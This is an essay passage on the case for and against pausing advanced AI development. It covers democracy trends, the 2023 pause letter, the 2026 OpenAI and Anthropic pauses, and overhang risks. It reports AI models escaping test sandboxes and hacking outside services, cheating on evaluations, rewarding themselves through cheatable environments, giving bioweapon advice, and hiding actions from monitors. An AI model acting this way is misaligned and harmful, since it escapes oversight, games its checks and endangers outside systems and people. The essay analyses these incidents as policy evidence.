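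Opinion within a single country can move faster. Gallup polls found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people in 1958 and 94% in 2021. Support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2023. These unusually large changes average about one and a half percentage points a year. Even at that pace, opinion would shift by only about three percentage points during a two-year delay.

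The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries about their beliefs since 1981. Christian Welzel, a political scientist who has long worked on the survey, argues in *Why the Future Is Democratic* (2021) that younger generations care more about freedom and equality than older ones, which should favour democracy as the young replace the old. But *Worldwide Divergence of Values* (2024), by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, found that attitudes to tolerance and self-expression had moved apart across 76 countries, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. Waiting might therefore improve values in some countries, such as Sweden, without improving them in the country that deploys advanced AI.

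Meanwhile, democracy has declined by the best-known measure, which the V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg produces by asking thousands of experts to score political systems. In its 2025 report, the institute counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024, the first time in more than twenty years that autocracies outnumbered democracies. About 72% of the world's people lived in autocracies. Democracy was weakening in 45 countries and growing stronger in 19.

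Experts' scores for democracy may partly reflect their pessimism. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at things anyone can count, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found little evidence of a worldwide decline over the past decade. But such counts can miss real damage, since a government that has taken over the press can still hold elections on time.

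If values or institutions are getting worse, the lock-in objection becomes a reason for haste. Suppose that whoever deploys advanced AI will permanently set the world's political system, and that there is now a 60% chance that they would choose a free one. If this chance rose by one percentage point a year, waiting ten years would raise it to 70%. If it fell by one point a year, waiting would lower it to 50%, and people would have died during those ten years for no benefit. Someone who thinks the choice will last a million years should care enormously about those ten points, so in the second case she should want to hurry.

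But a worldwide decline in democracy is not enough to justify haste. The trend among the people who would control the AI matters most, and it may differ from the world average. Democracy has also recovered from past declines. The political scientist Samuel Huntington counted two, from 1922 to 1942 and from 1958 to 1975, and larger advances followed both. By V-Dem's account the present decline has lasted about 25 years, longer than either, so another recovery might be decades away. And haste helps only if early deployment would make values permanent. If it only made them harder to change, a later autocrat could still retrain the models, and people would have gained little by hurrying.

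### The pause that companies refused in 2023

The safety case for a delay does not depend on whether values improve. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They wanted laboratories to use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts would check, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused to pause.

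No leading company paused, and no government forced one to. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July, and Google released its Gemini models in December. The letter did help bring the risks to public attention. In November 2023 Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety and set up an institute to test frontier models.

### What the pauses of 2026 changed

Companies began to pause some of their work three years later, after their own models attacked other people's computers. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had removed their usual safeguards because it expected them to stay inside a sandbox, a test environment isolated from the internet. The models found a software flaw that let them out. They hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*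 (2026).

OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems, then lifted these restrictions in stages. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites as reasons both the breach and early tests suggesting that an unreleased model, Astra, might be able to break into well-protected systems without human help.

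During the pause, OpenAI isolated its training environments more thoroughly and extended its monitoring. The new system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. In the most serious cases, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers.

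OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until 28 August and released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an evaluation in which researchers gave models very hard hacking tasks and left tempting ways to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the July breach, tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the evaluation and ran it in a simulation. The company also credits several long-running lines of research for Astra's better behaviour, so a two-week pause can explain only part of it.

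Less than three weeks after the release, another research model exploited a configuration error during training and reached a chatbot on the internet. OpenAI paused training again for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. After July it had removed many of its training systems' connections to the internet but kept some for services such as logging. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI had AI agents attack these services during the second pause, and the agents found weaknesses in almost every one. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and now trains its frontier models without internet access.

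The first pause had therefore left serious faults in place, and the second may have too. In October METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported several more weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

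That summer OpenAI had also delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections against misuse and unauthorised actions. Delaying a release denies customers a model's benefits more directly than pausing training, when the model does not yet exist.

Anthropic had similar incidents. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking tests that were supposed to be offline, and it later found a fourth case. It paused hacking tests of unreleased models by outside groups, and briefly its own, until it had built a program that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person. Both kinds of test had resumed by 31 August, when it published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). For several weeks it also paused its riskier training environments, which are simulated tasks that models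 learn from. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still waiting for human review or better monitoring.

An earlier pause at Anthropic is better evidence of what a delay can achieve. In April the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month because staff were building them faster than they could check them. Reviewers found problems in more than 10% of the environments, including tasks that a model could pass by cheating. To test the effects of such faults, Anthropic later trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems, and gave advice on making biological weapons to get a better score from a grading program. It had behaved much better before the training. The month spent removing these faults therefore probably prevented some dangerous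 behaviour.

Understanding the behaviour is taking much longer. In a later assessment, Anthropic could not find a single root cause for why its Mythos 5 model had dismissed signs that it was attacking real systems. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed such serious misbehaviour. When researchers recreated the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Opus 5 was already complete in July, so the summer's pauses can't explain its improvement. Accelerationists can fairly say that building the next model sometimes makes AI safer, but a model that takes severely harmful actions in about 30% of such tests is still far from safe.

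The harm from these pauses is harder to measure. OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total. If they delayed by 25 days an AI that would prevent one in ten of the world's 170,000 daily deaths, the result would be about 425,000 additional deaths. The true figure is probably far lower, because much of OpenAI's research continued and other companies kept working. Better containment may also have prevented another attack that could have led governments to impose a much longer delay.

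### How a delay can go wrong

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm besides postponing AI's benefits. Some have happened with other technologies, while others are guesses.

A pause could come too early, before researchers have systems worth studying. People might then decide that it was pointless and refuse a later pause that would have helped. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have been too early, but nobody tried it, so there is no direct evidence about whether it would have made people refuse a later one. Similarly, if people ignore a warning and no disaster follows, they may stop listening to those who gave it. This effect may not last, since heads of AI companies were asking for a slower pace three years after the 2023 letter.

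A partial pause can push work elsewhere. In 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells. Scientists continued with private money and in other countries, and in 2004 Californians voted to spend $3 billion on the field. The 1963 ban on most nuclear tests greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the governments that signed it moved their tests underground and carried out most of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear tests after signing.

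Governments have also cheated in secret. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then built a hidden programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The treaty had no inspections. The Soviet programme is strong evidence against relying on promises alone, though it is weaker evidence against an agreement with good inspections.

A pause with an exemption for national security could shift AI research from companies to militaries. Bostrom expects this to bring less openness, more work on destructive uses and a higher risk of coups. The European Union's AI Act already exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes, so lawmakers might well exempt them from a pause too. But nobody has shown that the European exemption has moved much research into the military.

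A halt meant to be temporary can also last. Between 1998 and 2004 the European Union approved no new genetically modified crops. The halt officially ended, but more than twenty years later European farmers grow only one such crop commercially, a type of maize. The halt also affected poor countries. In 2002 Zambia's government refused genetically modified maize as food aid while millions of its people were short of food, partly because it feared losing exports to Europe.

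Bostrom suggests two reasons why an AI pause might keep being extended. The people in charge might always prefer to end it a little later, like a swimmer who means to enter cold water but keeps waiting another minute. They might also always be healthy and middle-aged, with many years left to live, and so would gain by waiting. By the time they grew old, younger officials with the same reason to wait would have replaced them.

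Some pauses end on time. In July 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers largely complied, and in February 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules that let most of the work resume. This shows that a short pause can work, but it is weaker evidence that one would work for AI, because the biologists had a small field, a narrow list of experiments and no trillion-dollar companies to persuade.

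The last danger is an overhang, the unused computing power or better methods that build up during a pause and could make progress abrupt when it ends. Suppose companies normally triple the computing power in their largest training runs each year, and better methods triple what they get from each unit. Effective computing power then grows ninefold a year. If governments banned larger runs for two years while chipmakers and researchers carried on as before, the first run after the ban could use 81 times as much effective computing power as the last one before it. Without the ban, companies would have reached the same level in smaller steps and could have learned from each one.

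This calculation is a worst case. Investors would probably spend less on chips they could not fully use, and researchers need large runs to find out which methods work. If computing power and methods each improved by only 50% a year during the ban, the jump would be about fivefold. An accelerationist who says a pause would scare off investors should therefore worry less about an overhang. The pauses of 2026 were too short to test either forecast. In Bostrom's most extreme version, a ban lasts until people can run dangerous models on ordinary home computers, and after that nobody can control them.

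### How long one leader could wait

How long a company or country could wait without falling behind depends on how close its rivals are. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models overall. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Bostrom thought it unclear in 2026 which company was ahead, and put any lead at a few months.

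These estimates are uncertain, partly because they rely on test scores. A developer can tune a model to do well on public tests, so a rival may be further behind than it looks. A leading company may also have a better model that it has not released. Followers learn from the leader's products, so they might slow down too if the leader stopped releasing them.

Even a few months' delay could be useful at the right moment. In the scenario described earlier, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up greatly once AGI exists. A three-month delay would remove about 26% of the remaining risk, and seven months about 36%. If research instead removed a steady 10% a year, three months would remove less than 3% and seven months about 6%. A company with a small lead should therefore save that lead until it has a system whose dangers it can study directly, unless its current models are too dangerous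 to train safely.

Bostrom compares three ways of arranging a delay:

| Kind of delay | How long it could last | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The leading company uses up its lead | A few months, until a rival catches up | It ends before the company has solved the problem |
| One government orders a moratorium | Months without losing the lead, longer if the country accepts falling behind | Work moves abroad or into the military, or officials keep the ban too long |
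| Governments agree on a prohibition | Years or decades | Some countries cheat, or enforcement becomes oppressive and the ban permanent |

Bostrom finds the first kind relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends on its own. OpenAI's pauses come closest to it. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*, Altman said in August that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime". Such a delay depends on the leading company's willingness to lose money, and it gets shorter as competition increases.

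A national moratorium would stop domestic rivals from overtaking a careful company. If the United States imposed one, China might catch up in about seven months, judging by Epoch's average, or perhaps later if chip shortages held it back. Bostrom thinks a government is more likely to end a moratorium on time if officials adopt it for practical reasons than if a mass movement against AI demands it. The government could instead allow any system that met a safety standard, but officials might struggle to write one precise enough to apply.

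The argument about values depends on the longest delay, and only an international agreement could delay advanced AI for decades. But such a delay is also the most likely to become permanent, and a body strong enough to enforce it everywhere could itself lock in bad values. Researchers who want to test a particular system need much less time.

Bostrom suggests a smaller agreement for them. If American and Chinese developers were level when dangerous systems came within reach, both countries could suspend their largest training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors could confirm that the biggest data centres were idle. Checking this would be easier than working out what a busy data centre was calculating, because an idle one uses much less electricity. But an idle centre can't be used to answer a nurse's questions or search for new drugs, so governments would need to keep others running for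 such work.
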